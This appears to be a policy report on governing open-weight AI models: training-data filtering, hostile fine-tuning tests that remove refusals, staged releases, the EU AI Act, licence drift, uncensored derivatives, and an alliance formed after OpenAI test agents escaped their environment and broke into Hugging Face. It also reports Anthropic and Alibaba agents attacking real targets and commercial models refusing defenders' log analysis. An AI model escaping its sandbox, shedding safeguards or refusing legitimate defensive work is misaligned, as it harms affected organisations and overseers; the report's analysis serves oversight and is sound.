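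Hacking is harder to filter because it overlaps heavily with ordinary programming. A model can also learn it after its pretraining data has been filtered. Z.ai built GLM-5.3, its main model of August 2026, on the same base model as the previous version and improved it only through later training. The company's model card, *GLM-5.3*, reports that the model's score on ExploitBench, a test of turning software flaws into working attacks, rose from 24.4 to 54.4. Z.ai wrote that this ability "developed faster than we expected". The gain should not have been a complete surprise, because Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai had trained the model to find vulnerabilities by having it practise in controlled environments.

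Filtering also hurts a developer's business less in biology than in hacking. A general-purpose chatbot loses few customers if it knows little about dangerous viruses, and the filter adds less than 1 percent to the computing bill, so even a modest concern for reputation could be enough reason to filter. But programmers pay for models that understand software flaws, and Z.ai advertised GLM-5.3 on that ability. Removing it would take away part of what a developer sells.

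### Testing the model an attacker could make

A normal safety test of an open-weight model measures how it behaves at release, including its refusals. Wallace and colleagues instead tried to build the most dangerous version of gpt-oss that a skilled attacker could. They assumed an attacker with good engineers and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but without the means to train such a model from scratch.

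They first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests until it almost never refused. For biology, they then trained it to use a web browser and to answer questions from specialised datasets, including laboratory protocols with deliberate errors for it to find. For hacking, they trained it on puzzles from security competitions. They compared the results with OpenAI's closed model o3 and open-weight models from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba.

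The altered gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's own four biology tests and did worse on the others. On tests run with SecureBio, a non-profit, it performed about as well as o3 and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek's model with a browser. It did worse than o3 overall on hacking. OpenAI had already judged o3 below "High", the level at which a model would give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) records that the company's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that gpt-oss did not reach that level either.

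OpenAI did not give the other companies' models the same hostile training, so it understated what an attacker could do with them and made gpt-oss's added risk look larger than it was. That is a reasonable error for a company deciding whether to release its own model. The bigger weakness is that there is no agreed test, so a developer could choose the attacks its model happens to resist. Casper and colleagues note that researchers have mostly studied fine-tuning. Attackers can also merge models, delete parts of them or alter their internal signals.

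Thinking Machines followed a similar procedure in July 2026 with Inkling, its first open-weight model. It trained a version to comply with harmful requests and gave four outside organisations early access. Scale AI tested for general misuse, Handshake AI for harm to vulnerable users, FAR.AI for help with weapons and hacking, and Apollo Research for scheming and sabotage. The company reports that none found a meaningful increase in risk over existing open-weight models.

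Thinking Machines published these findings mostly as short summaries. In the blog post *Inkling*, software developer Willison (2026) found the model card much shorter than those of other American companies, with almost no information about the training data. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) adds that the last phase of training used data generated by other open models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. A developer that filters web text but then trains on the output of another company's model may still pick up material that company did not filter.

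Developers have a respectable excuse for publishing less, since a full account of how to make a model dangerous would help people who want to do so. Wallace and colleagues weighed this risk and decided that a general description was safe to share. But an attacker would learn very little from the amount of text removed or a model's scores before and after an attack. O'Brien and colleagues found that several leading developers mentioned filtering their data, but none gave precise details of what they had removed or how they had checked that the filtering worked.

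### Two weeks' delay for GLM-5.3

When Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026, it held back the weights because of the model's hacking ability and at first gave access only to selected security partners. eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* quotes Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, who knew of no earlier case of a Chinese company publicly citing safety as the reason for such a delay. KIberblick's *GLM-5.3* (2026) reports that the weights appeared on Hugging Face on 28 August.

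A staged release gives defenders time to find and fix flaws before attackers have the same tool. Z.ai said its models had already found 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 open-source projects. Two weeks is a short time to fix that many, especially when volunteers maintain much of the software. Z.ai also lost little by waiting, since it gave up two weeks of downloads and gained a good deal of publicity for the model's abilities.

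The Chinese technology news site IT之家 reports in *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御* (2026) that Z.ai spent the two weeks on additional safety evaluation. The model card released with the weights gives detailed scores but no findings from that evaluation, so outsiders cannot tell what would have led Z.ai to wait longer. The licence requires a security review only from companies with annual revenue above $10 billion that want to offer the model as a service, so a criminal group would not need one.

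*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts this temporary restriction with the approach of OpenAI and Anthropic, which require organisations to register before using their models that are best at hacking. An open-weight developer can require registration only until it releases the weights.

Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights after a less reassuring test. According to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*, outside testing agencies found that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting to develop exploits or carry out offensive operations. The same tests partly support the decision to publish, because Kimi K3 failed to run code of its choosing through any of 41 flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, while the strongest models in the comparison did so for 20 on average.

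### What developers promised

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen AI companies promised to publish safety frameworks and define the level of risk they would consider intolerable. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below that level. The signatories included OpenAI, Google, Meta, Amazon, the French company Mistral and China's Zhipu AI, now called Z.ai. Each company sets its own limits, and the British and South Korean governments, which convened the summit, cannot penalise a company that breaks its promises.

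In December 2024, seventeen Chinese companies, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and Zhipu, also signed voluntary commitments drawn up by China's AI Industry Alliance. They promised to set up safety teams, test their models by attacking them and be more open about risks.

Casper and colleagues read the documentation for the most downloaded model family that each of ten organisations released in 2025, looking for five safeguards: safer training data, training that resists tampering, tests of tampering, staged release, and ways to trace derivatives. Six of the ten mentioned safer training data, some in a sentence or two. Only OpenAI reported tampering tests. None mentioned any of the other three safeguards.

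| Developer | Promise | What it reported or did |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (US) | Seoul | gpt-oss, 2025: a paragraph on data and a separate paper on hostile fine-tuning |
| Thinking Machines (US) | Its own plan for staged release, 2026 | Inkling, 2026: hostile fine-tuning and four outside testers, with brief results |
| Alibaba (China) | Chinese commitments | Qwen3, 2025: one to three sentences on data |
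| DeepSeek (China) | Chinese commitments | DeepSeek-R1, 2025: none of the five |
| Z.ai (China) | Seoul and Chinese commitments | GLM-4.5, 2025: none of the five. GLM-5.3, 2026: two-week delay |

The survey measures openness better than safety, because a company may do safety work without writing it up. It is also a year old. Since then, Thinking Machines has joined the developers that report testing their models with hostile fine-tuning, and Z.ai has joined those that have released a model in stages. Still, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai had all promised more openness only months before publishing these models.

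European developers did no better in the survey. Black Forest Labs, a German company, described the training data for its FLUX image models in one to three sentences, and Britain's Stability AI mentioned none of the five safeguards for Stable Diffusion. None of the ten language models surveyed came from Mistral.

Amazon wrote its safety framework to honour its endorsement of the Seoul commitments. In it, Amazon promises that its frontier models will not expose "critical capabilities" that could create severe risks. When Amazon runs a model itself, it can keep that promise by blocking dangerous requests. For a model whose weights it releases, such as Ergo, the promise is useful only if it also holds for the versions other people make.

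In their November 2026 framework for Concordia and Z.ai, Tse and colleagues tell developers to judge an open-weight model by what a well-resourced attacker could get out of it, and to set stricter limits than for a closed one. The framework sorts models into three zones. Developers may publish a green model in full, should restrict or stage the release of a yellow one, and should suspend the release of a red one. Under the framework, developers should weigh four factors together (who might misuse the model, what it can do, where people will run it and how well society could cope), with no separate test for each. That is sensible given how little anyone can measure, but it lets two developers put the same model in different zones and both claim to have followed the framework. The framework presents GLM-5.3 as an example of good practice, a judgement in which Z.ai had an obvious interest.

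Other proposals are no more binding. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) recommends matching the degree of openness to a model's risk. Thinking Machines wants to widen access in stages, from a limited group of users to everyone, and to publish weights only if the evidence supports doing so. It admits it has not yet decided what evidence would justify moving to the next stage or what should stop a release.

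### If one of ten developers refuses

Suppose ten developers can each publish an equally capable model, and each has a 95 percent chance of removing a dangerous ability first. If they decide independently, the chance that all ten do so is

0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60.

So even if all ten developers are very conscientious, there is a 40 percent chance that at least one releases a model with the ability. If each complies with probability 0.9, the chance that all ten comply is only 35 percent. To raise that chance to 95 percent, each would have to be about 99.5 percent reliable. Developers also face the choice again with every new model. If the very conscientious developers release two models each, the chance that they all comply both times is 36 percent, down from 60 percent for one release.

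Developers watch one another, and those in the same country answer to the same government, so their decisions are not independent. If all ten always made the same choice, the chance of full compliance would be 95 percent instead of 60, but there would be a 5 percent chance that nobody complied. Competition can discourage compliance. When nine developers have removed an ability that some customers want, the tenth can win those customers by keeping it.

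Developers' release decisions depend on one another partly because of how they test for safety. OpenAI and Thinking Machines both asked whether their model would add much to the risk from models that people could already download. This is reasonable for a single release, because withholding a model protects hardly anyone if an equally dangerous one is already available. But once one developer publishes a more dangerous model, every other developer can truthfully say that a similar one would add little risk. The least careful of the strong developers then sets the standard for the rest. Tse and colleagues warn that small increases in risk, each acceptable alone, can add up over many releases. They suggest that developers periodically check the total, though no one is responsible for doing so.

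The calculation covers only the case where all ten comply, but partial compliance is often worth having. If the only holdout is six months behind, the dangerous ability reaches the public six months later, and defenders can use the time to repair software or prepare medical countermeasures. The holdout's model may also be worse, so attackers fail more often. Filtering can make misuse harder even when it cannot prevent it, since the attacker has to find the missing material, train the model on it and have the hardware. KIberblick puts the minimum memory for running GLM-5.3 at 217 GB, far more than a home computer has. These obstacles might lead an amateur to give up, though they would barely slow a government's hackers.

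How much it helps for some developers to filter and test their models depends on the harm. Every user discouraged from committing fraud or making sexual deepfakes reduces the harm. But one determined group with one unfiltered model may be enough to create a weapon that could start a pandemic, in which case nine other developers who were careful would have done little more than delay it.

### What the EU AI Act requires

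The EU's AI Act imposes legal duties on any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, including companies based in China or the United States. Since August 2025, these companies have had to adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Companies that release a model under a free and open licence do not have to write the technical documentation required of others, unless the model poses "systemic risk".

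The Act presumes systemic risk when training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. A common estimate is six operations for each token and each parameter the model uses to process it. Willison reports that Inkling uses 41 billion of its parameters at a time and trained on 45 trillion tokens, which gives

6 × 41 billion × 45 trillion ≈ 1.1 × 10²⁵.

By this rough estimate, Inkling is just over the threshold. Smaller open-weight models, including most that people run at home, are well below it.

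A provider above the threshold must evaluate its model, including by attacking it, reduce any systemic risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft, even if it releases the model under an open licence. These duties come from the Act, although Tse and colleagues attribute them to the EU's Code of Practice, which is a voluntary way of showing compliance. Mistral and OpenAI have signed the code, but Meta refused. The Act does not require anyone to filter data or to test a model by fine-tuning it for harm, though a provider could hardly assess the risks of publishing weights without considering what others will do to them.

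Someone who modifies a model also becomes a provider if the change significantly alters the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, as Tse and colleagues explain. The European Commission's guidelines suggest checking whether the modification used more than a third of the computing that went into the original. Hardly any fine-tuner comes close. The longest attack in *Deep Ignorance* used 305 million tokens on a model trained on 550 billion, or about 0.06 percent, so an attacker could use 600 times as many and still be below a third.

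The law therefore applies mainly to the few companies that train the largest models, whose decisions also matter most at the frontier. From August 2026, the Commission can fine them up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A change that benefits only outsiders needs a lasting penalty like this to enforce it. The fine should matter to Alibaba, which sells cloud computing in Europe, but less to a developer with no European business. The Commission can also order a provider to withdraw a model from the EU market, but that would not remove copies people had already downloaded.

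## Whether fine-tuners follow licences and keep safeguards

Developers release many open-weight models with two protections: a licence that limits how people may use the model, and training that makes it refuse harmful requests. Both depend on fine-tuners, who can drop either one and still have a working model.

### Who fine-tunes

More than 200,000 companies use Hugging Face to find, test, customise or deploy models, according to Nvidia's chief executive, Huang (2026), in *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*. A company that fine-tunes a model for its own customers has little reason to publish the result.

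*Responsible AI in the OSS*, by Chakraborti, Prestoza and colleagues, examined 456,545 ready-to-use models that were on Hugging Face in June 2024 and found that individuals had contributed 87.6 percent of them. About 86 percent had never received a proposed change from anybody else, and only 5.5 percent powered an app on the site. Not all of these models are derivatives, but few individuals can afford to train a large model from scratch. Hobbyists fine-tune for role-play, fiction and art, and some simply want to learn how.

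### Licence terms that should follow the model

Ordinary open-source licences, such as Apache 2.0 and MIT, let people use software for any purpose. Some AI developers instead use licences that list forbidden uses. Responsible AI Licences (RAIL), one family of these, cover early versions of Stable Diffusion and the multilingual language model BLOOM.

Meta and Google wrote their own licence terms. The licence for Google's Gemma models restricts uses such as generating pornography. Meta's licence for Llama 3 forbids people to train other models on the model's output, bars commercial use by companies with more than 700 million monthly users, and requires derivatives to have "Llama 3" in their names. These three terms protect Meta's business more than the public.

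Such terms only work if each person who passes the model on also passes on the terms. Gemma's licence requires anyone who shares the model or a derivative to give the recipient a copy of the agreement. If someone fine-tunes Gemma to write stories and shares the result without Google's terms, a person who then compresses that model may never learn that the terms exist. Longpre and colleagues found that 7 percent of downloads on Hugging Face were of models at least two such modifications away from the original.

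Laufer and colleagues compared the licences of 320,065 pairs of models and their derivatives. In 15 percent of pairs, the derivative had a different licence. Most changes were from restrictive licences to looser ones. When a derivative dropped Gemma's terms, its new licence was most often Apache 2.0 or MIT, which restrict no uses. Random mistakes would have gone in both directions about equally. But fine-tuners who carelessly entered the most familiar licence would produce the same pattern as those who wanted to escape Google's terms, so the data cannot show how many of the changes were deliberate.

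The 15 percent also doesn't measure how often people violate licences, because Apache 2.0 lets them release derivatives under other terms, and someone who copies a licence faithfully may still ignore it. Relabelling a Gemma derivative as Apache 2.0 probably doesn't cancel Google's conditions, since a fine-tuner cannot give away rights that Google kept. But a user who sees "Apache 2.0" on the page has no reason to look for those conditions.

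### Has anyone enforced a use restriction?

There seems to be no public case of a developer suing a fine-tuner for breaking a model's licence. The developer would have to learn what someone was doing on a private computer, identify a person who may use a pseudonym, and sue a volunteer whose work helps make the model popular.

The nearest thing to enforcement came from a hosting site. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Removes Singing AI Models of Xi Jinping* reports that a Hugging Face co-founder took down a model that imitated the Chinese president's voice. The co-founder said making models for "political purposes" broke the terms of separate software underlying the model. Similar models of Joe Biden stayed up, and China was blocking Hugging Face at the time, so the software's terms may not have been the main reason for the removal.

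Meta tried to control access to Llama 3 by requiring people to accept its terms and give contact details before downloading. In the discussions that followed, Choksi, Mandel and Benthall (2025), in *The Brief and Wondrous Life of Open Models*, found dozens of users complaining that Meta had turned them down, and others pointing them to copies uploaded elsewhere. They warn that use restrictions can become "governance theater", which shields the publisher from liability without doing much to reduce harm.

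Licence terms do restrain some people. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (2026) made models without refusals to study them, and released most of them. It kept five Gemma models private because Google's policy might forbid sharing them, even though other people had already published similar versions. Use restrictions probably work best on people with a reputation and a job to protect, who are also the least likely to misuse a model.

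### What model cards leave out

A model card is a page describing what a model is for, how its maker tested it and where it fails, but uploaders can leave it blank. Chakraborti and colleagues found an account of testing for 15.9 percent of the 456,545 models and an account of risks or limits for only 2.2 percent. Earlier surveys found higher shares, partly because they counted placeholder text such as "More information needed", which some training tools insert automatically. When a card lists no risks, a reader cannot tell whether the maker looked and found none or never looked, much as the kernel's maintainers could not interpret a missing Assisted-by tag.

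The researchers looked more closely at the 7,092 models of known size with published training data (the paper's abstract gives 7,902, apparently with two digits swapped). Makers described the risks of 7.9 percent of these models. The odds that they did so were about two and a half times as high when they also reported test results.

Success in competition, by contrast, was associated with a lower chance that a model's card described risks. Of these models, 789 had entered the Open LLM Leaderboard, Hugging Face's main ranking, which in 2023 and 2024 scored language models on six tests of subjects such as school science, common sense and mathematics. The odds that a card described risks were 53 percent lower for each standard deviation increase in the model's score. A one-standard-deviation increase would lower the group's average chance of 8.7 percent to about 4 percent.

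This finding rests on only about 69 models with any description of risks, and it does not show that competing made anyone careless. But entrants got no credit on the leaderboard for describing their models' faults. Companies on the leaderboard were also less likely than others to describe risks, so volunteers' lack of time cannot fully explain the missing descriptions.

Documentation also shrinks as people adapt a model. Laufer and colleagues found that a derivative's model card is on average about half as long as its parent's. Some of this shortening is harmless, since the fine-tuner can refer readers to the parent's card. About 30 percent of derivatives had cards containing a phrase such as "automatically generated", which suggests that the training software wrote at least part of them.

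### Communities that last six weeks

A kernel contributor who breaks a rule has to submit the next patch to the same maintainers. Choksi and colleagues looked for groups on Hugging Face that might govern a model in a similar way. They collected data on 1.12 million models from May 2022 to December 2024, and only 8.5 percent had received even one comment or proposed change. Activity around a model lasted 43 days on average and involved about two people. The groups that attracted the most people also tended to decline most steeply.

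One reason is that outsiders can correct a finished model's documentation but can hardly improve its weights a few lines at a time, as they could with a program's code. When a better model comes out, they leave. Geneformer, a model for analysing gene activity, was an exception. Its maintainer represented a group of researchers, answered requests and received substantial code from outsiders.

Some groups do last, but they move from model to model. People who run models with MLX, Apple's machine-learning software, gathered around each new release and then left for the next one. A norm would therefore have a better chance if it were tied to a tool that people keep using rather than to a single model. The study may also miss longer friendships and arguments on Discord and Reddit.

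### How many models have lost their refusals

Removing a model's refusals takes little expertise or money, as Petropoulos, Özcan and Reddel point out in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* They add that hundreds of versions of OpenAI's gpt-oss with refusals removed have appeared since its release.

The most detailed recent count is *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), by the AI security company 10a Labs. An earlier study, Sokhansanj's *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (2025), also measured downloads. Two news reports give later but simpler counts: WYSU's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026) and Stokel-Walker's *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (2026).

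| Source | What it counted on Hugging Face | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Sokhansanj | Pages matching terms such as "uncensored" or "roleplay", September 2025 | 8,608 |
| 10a Labs | Original models with refusals removed, January 2024 to early March 2026 | 3,471 |
| 10a Labs | Compressed copies of such models, same period | 8,164 |
| WYSU | Models with one common label, May 2026 | Over 6,000, up from about 600 in 2024 |
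| Stokel-Walker | Models with any of three common labels, July 2026 | Over 6,500 |

The totals differ mainly because each source searched for different words. 10a Labs also used an AI model to sort its results and did not check the sorting against human judgement. Even its combined figure is less than half a percent of the models on Hugging Face, but the number is growing quickly. Makers published about 89 originals a month before an easy-to-use tool appeared in November 2025, and about 338 a month afterwards.

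Sokhansanj counted 43.1 million downloads of modified models up to September 2025, while one popular Alibaba model had 38.4 million. The total excludes 837 models with no download data and includes repeated downloads of the same file by one program. Sokhansanj also gave 20 of the modified models 50 unsafe requests. They complied with 80 percent on average, compared with 19 percent for unmodified models.

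In the 10a Labs data, at least 1,055 accounts had made the originals, and 61 percent of those accounts had published just one. Distribution is far more concentrated, with three accounts producing 52 percent of the compressed copies, which run easily on home computers. One of the three converts models of every sort, so such models were only 6 percent of its output.

### Why people make them, and what can go wrong

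Some developers object to the refusals themselves. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who wrote a popular tool for removing them, told NPR that a very small set of companies decides what is acceptable, creating a stifling intellectual climate. He also fears that powerful people will keep unrestricted models for themselves. Ordinary users complain more mildly that chatbots sometimes refuse innocent requests.

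Other people need a model that will discuss crime. Noam Schwartz, who runs the AI security company Alice, mentions cybersecurity research and catching criminals as uses, and Samuel Hunter, a terrorism researcher, says police may use such models to simulate attacks. *Unrestricted AI API + Enterprise Policy Gateway*, a seller's website, advertises a model without refusals to security testers, content moderators, researchers and defence contractors, but it doesn't show whether any of them buy it.

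Evidence of misuse is patchy because the models run on private machines. 10a Labs found 1,643 applications on the code-sharing site GitHub that used or recommended such models. It classed a quarter as openly malicious, with purposes such as fraud or writing malware, and the rest could be used for good or harm. NPR reports that a person in a pro-ISIS chat room claimed to have used an "uncensored" AI to research explosives. Hunter worries less about the information in the models' responses than about their tone, which is sometimes cheerful and encouraging when a user proposes an attack.

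The danger also grows with the original model's ability. Stokel-Walker cites tests by Anthropic in which Z.ai's GLM-5.3 wrote working attacks on known browser flaws in 12 percent of attempts. In a separate test, a version without its safeguards complied with every harmful request.

People who release models with the refusals removed can reply that a determined criminal could remove the refusals without help. Alan Woodward, a security researcher at the University of Surrey, accepts this but sees a difference between that and giving everyone a finished model.

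### What a fine-tuner loses by ignoring a norm

Fine-tuners currently face almost no consequences for dropping a licence or a risk warning. They still have a working model and a page on Hugging Face, and they may gain users. By contrast, a certificate authority that defied the browser makers lost its customers, and a kernel contributor who omits the sign-off line cannot get a patch accepted. The EU AI Act's duties for model providers apply to hardly any fine-tuners.

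Many fine-tuners, however, don't mean to remove safeguards or licence terms. Experiments with Wikipedia articles have shown that training on harmless text can weaken refusals, and a wrong licence label may be an oversight. Better defaults could help these people without penalising anyone. The starting model is specified in the training tool, so the tool could copy that model's licence and restrictions onto the new model's card. It could also test the model with the same harmful requests before and after training and publish both results. Somebody would have to write and maintain the test, as Hugging Face did with the software for safetensors. Anyone who wanted to remove the refusals could still switch the test off.

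Hosts could add labels to models. Hugging Face already shows malware scan results next to each file, and it could also flag a derivative whose licence is looser than its parent's, at least where the uploader has named the parent. Chakraborti and colleagues suggest promoting well-documented models and designing leaderboards that measure more than performance. Ranking well-documented models higher in search results would give fine-tuners who want an audience a reason of their own to write a proper model card. But a label saying that a model no longer refuses requests would attract some users as well as warn others, and makers already advertise this in their models' names.

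Hugging Face can also remove models under its own rules, which forbid models designed to break into systems or generate malicious code. ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms, quotes a rule that also requires uploaders to minimise the risk that a model could produce child abuse or pro-terror material. In October 2026 Hugging Face took down a version of GLM-5.3 that its maker had advertised for offensive hacking. Other models by the same maker stayed up, and Hugging Face did not answer Stokel-Walker's questions about the difference.

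According to 10a Labs, removing makers' accounts one by one would achieve little because other accounts hold copies. Acting on the few large redistributors might achieve more. One of the top three, which had 936 compressed copies, has disappeared from Hugging Face since the study, though 10a Labs says copies remain elsewhere. Ollama, a program for running models at home that has its own catalogue, may have even more influence. Of the applications 10a Labs found, 43 percent mentioned Ollama and 14 percent mentioned direct downloads from Hugging Face. One family of models powered 30 percent of the applications, mainly because Ollama's catalogue offers it by default. If Ollama stopped listing that family, users could still install it from a file, but fewer developers would probably do so.

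Corporate buyers could press the fine-tuners who sell to them to follow licences and keep safeguards. Businesses have lawyers, and Choksi and colleagues found users asking under several models whether they could use them commercially. A bank buying a chatbot could make the contract conditional on the supplier naming the original model, complying with its licence and showing how the fine-tuned version responds to harmful requests. Such conditions would not affect hobbyists with no customers, and some buyers want fewer safeguards. Venice.ai, which sells access to many models, commissioned a version of a Mistral model that rarely refuses requests, and volunteers republished it in 73 compressed copies.

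## The Open Secure AI Alliance and its plan for sharing incidents

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face. Less than three weeks after Hugging Face disclosed the break-in, more than 120 organisations had joined an alliance to promote open tools for defending against such attacks. Several of them had also drafted an incident-reporting system that would ask companies to admit their failures but offer them little protection for doing so.

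### The logs that commercial models refused

Hugging Face's monitoring detected the intrusion, and its staff then had to reconstruct what the agents had done from more than 17,000 recorded actions. They first sent the logs to leading commercial models. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because the logs contained many real attack commands and the safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face did not name the models, but *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* identifies them as Anthropic's Claude Opus and Fable.

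The staff switched to Z.ai's open-weight model GLM-5.2, ran it on their own machines, and finished an analysis in hours that would normally have taken days. SC Media quotes Hugging Face advising other defenders to have a capable model vetted and ready on their own infrastructure before an incident. This avoids refusals and keeps the attacker's data, including any stolen passwords, on the defenders' own systems.

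When Hugging Face disclosed the attack, it still did not know whose agents were responsible. It found out five days later, on 21 July, when OpenAI published an account. Fortune (2026) reported on 29 July that OpenAI had since added seven bullet points and promised more in the coming weeks.

### Who joined the alliance

On 24 July, leading companies and groups in open AI responded with an open letter urging US policymakers to treat open weights as strategic infrastructure, according to OpenMined's *Hugging Face had to leave the commercial APIs*. Three days later, the chipmaker NVIDIA launched the Open Secure AI Alliance with about two dozen founding members. SiliconANGLE's *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120* (2026) reported that it had more than 120 members by 4 August. Members include cloud companies such as Microsoft and Amazon, security firms such as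 CrowdStrike, and large users of software such as Visa and Capital One. Hugging Face, Mistral and Thinking Machines also joined.

The member list in NVIDIA's *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance* does not include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot or Z.ai. The alliance used Z.ai's GLM-5.2 as its main example of why defenders need open models, even though Z.ai is not a member. Alibaba's Qwen models are the basis for most new derivatives. Nobody has said publicly whether the Chinese developers were invited. NVIDIA's launch post presents AI security as a choice facing "the United States and its partners", which is unlikely to encourage them to join.

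NVIDIA initially ran the alliance. *NVIDIA’s Open Secure AI Alliance Moves to Linux Foundation* (Vaughan-Nichols, 2026) reports that the company handed it to the Linux Foundation on 2 September, which should make rivals more willing to contribute. The foundation is a neutral host that had been a partner from the start and already hosts many projects shared by competing companies. NVIDIA still has influence, however. NVIDIA and Hugging Face were two of the five companies that led the drafting of the reporting system, and NVIDIA has announced that it will buy Hugging Face.

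### The argument over open weights

NVIDIA argues that open models let every defender inspect, adapt and run their own tools, so no single company's failure or refusal can leave everyone exposed. It accepts that people can strip the safeguards from an open model, but says closed systems carry risks too. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, objects that a developer cannot revoke or update weights after releasing them.

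NVIDIA's reply doesn't answer that objection, since nobody can shut down every copy of GLM-5.2. But that lack of control also meant no provider could refuse to let Hugging Face use the model.

The break-in is poor evidence for or against releasing weights, because the attacking models were closed and still in testing. The investigation is good evidence that defenders need some capable model that nobody can withhold from them. It is weaker evidence that every more powerful model should be released, because Hugging Face needed a model to read attack logs, which takes less dangerous skill than carrying out the attack, and a model that was already public was able to do it.

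Closed providers could also solve part of the problem by approving security teams in advance. OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy technology, suggests that Hugging Face could have sent proof that the logs came from its own systems, and the provider could have made a narrow exception. OpenMined was promoting its own methods, and the provider would still decide whether to make the exception, perhaps in the middle of an attack.

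Both sides also have money at stake. NVIDIA sells chips to anyone who runs a model, so it gains when thousands of companies run their own instead of renting access from a few providers. Cloud companies rent out the machines, and security firms sell products to protect the agents. Anthropic sells access to closed models, and competitors' free weights put pressure on its prices. A policy decision was also at stake. OpenMined says the US government was reportedly considering restrictions on Chinese open-weight models, and NVIDIA, in its post, asks policymakers to avoid blanket restrictions on open frontier systems.

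### Sharing tools is the easy part

Members have contributed a lot of software. NVIDIA's *AI Leaders Propose SAFE Guidelines for Cybersecurity Transparency* lists a scanner that checks language models for data leaks, Microsoft's tools for attacking a model to find its weaknesses, and Amazon's language for specifying what an agent may do. Uber published parts of the system it uses to reconstruct what its agents did and why, which covers more than 200,000 agent sessions a day.

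Some of this would have happened without the alliance. NVIDIA's launch post lists safetensors among the contributions, but that format is almost four years older than the alliance. Publishing a tool also tends to benefit the publisher, who gains users and free improvements and may sell a related product. By the adoption rule, then, members don't need the threat of a penalty to publish their tools.

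Membership in the Open Secure AI Alliance does not seem to carry any duties. The group's home page, *AI security has to be built in the open*, invites new members to contribute tools, work on shared standards and help shape guidance for policymakers. It does not ask developers to filter their training data or test a model for misuse before publishing its weights. Only the proposed reporting system would oblige members to do something unpleasant.

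### What SAFE would require

The Linux Foundation published a draft of the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE) for comment on 4 August. Cisco, CrowdStrike, Red Hat, NVIDIA and Hugging Face led the drafting. SAFE is meant for AI developers, companies that deploy models, cloud and tool providers, researchers and operators of critical infrastructure. Government agencies could take part only as "non-controlling observers", according to Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026).

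Under the draft, a member would have to report a test in which its agent got into another company's real database, even if nobody intended it. The draft specifically rules out the excuse that the environment seemed to be simulated. Members would also have to report leaks of confidential information, certain near misses, and cases where an agent kept probing a live system after its operator suspected it had no permission.

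The member would first preserve the evidence, including the agent's prompts, the record of its actions, the tools it used and the permissions it had. The member would then follow a timetable, which Axios and Cybersecurity Dive describe.

| Deadline | What the member does |
|---|---|
| As soon as possible | Tells the organisation its agent affected |
| 72 hours | Tells customers if there is a credible risk that their data was exposed |
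| 4 business days | Sends SAFE a confidential first report |
| 30 days | Publishes preliminary findings, unless security, legal or investigative reasons prevent it |
| 90 days | Reports on what it has repaired |

SAFE would compare reports from different members to find failures that recur in the model, the software around it or the people supervising it. It would then recommend fixes. The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) says these could include tests, detection rules and recommended settings that other companies can use directly. The same process would apply to open and closed models.

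The foundation describes SAFE as a way to learn, without a focus on blame or enforcement. Neither the foundation nor the press coverage mentions any penalty for a member that doesn't share an incident.

These deadlines might not have changed much in July, even if OpenAI had been a member. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on Thursday 16 July, and OpenAI gave its account on Tuesday, three business days later. A duty to tell the victim as soon as possible could have helped Hugging Face sooner, but only once OpenAI knew its own agents were responsible.

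Companies do not always know when their own models have caused an incident. On 31 July Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had attacked real targets during tests that a configuration error had left connected to the internet. Justin Philip Flores, commenting under CircleID's *Safe for Whom?*, says that Anthropic did not check its logs for such attacks until OpenAI made its disclosure. Flores also says that a cloud firewall caught an Alibaba agent's escape, which the team first took for an ordinary security incident and later reported as an anecdote in a long research paper.

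Downloaded models make this even harder. When a modified copy of an open-weight model is used in an attack on a company, the model's developer has no logs to preserve. The person running the copy has the logs, and may be the attacker.

### Why pilots report their mistakes

The draft is modeled on NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System. Gabriel Accascina, a pilot and former United Nations official who wrote *Safe for Whom?*, once used the system after misunderstanding a controller and flying through a corner of restricted airspace. Another transmission had drowned out the instruction to stay clear. No accident resulted, but the same confusion could have caused a collision on another day.

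Accascina reported the mistake partly because that was safer than staying silent. The report went to NASA, which cannot punish pilots, and the regulator waives fines for inadvertent violations if the pilot reports them within ten days. NASA removes the pilot's name before adding a report to its database. TinyFish's *Flight Recorders Without Immunity* says the system has received more than a million reports without exposing a reporter's identity.

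SAFE has no comparable protection. TinyFish, which builds AI agents, points out that reports would go to the alliance, and that the draft leaves regulators and injured parties free to use their legal rights. The detailed records a member keeps for everyone's benefit could therefore be used against it in court. A company's lawyers would have good reason to advise against reporting anything outsiders had not already noticed.

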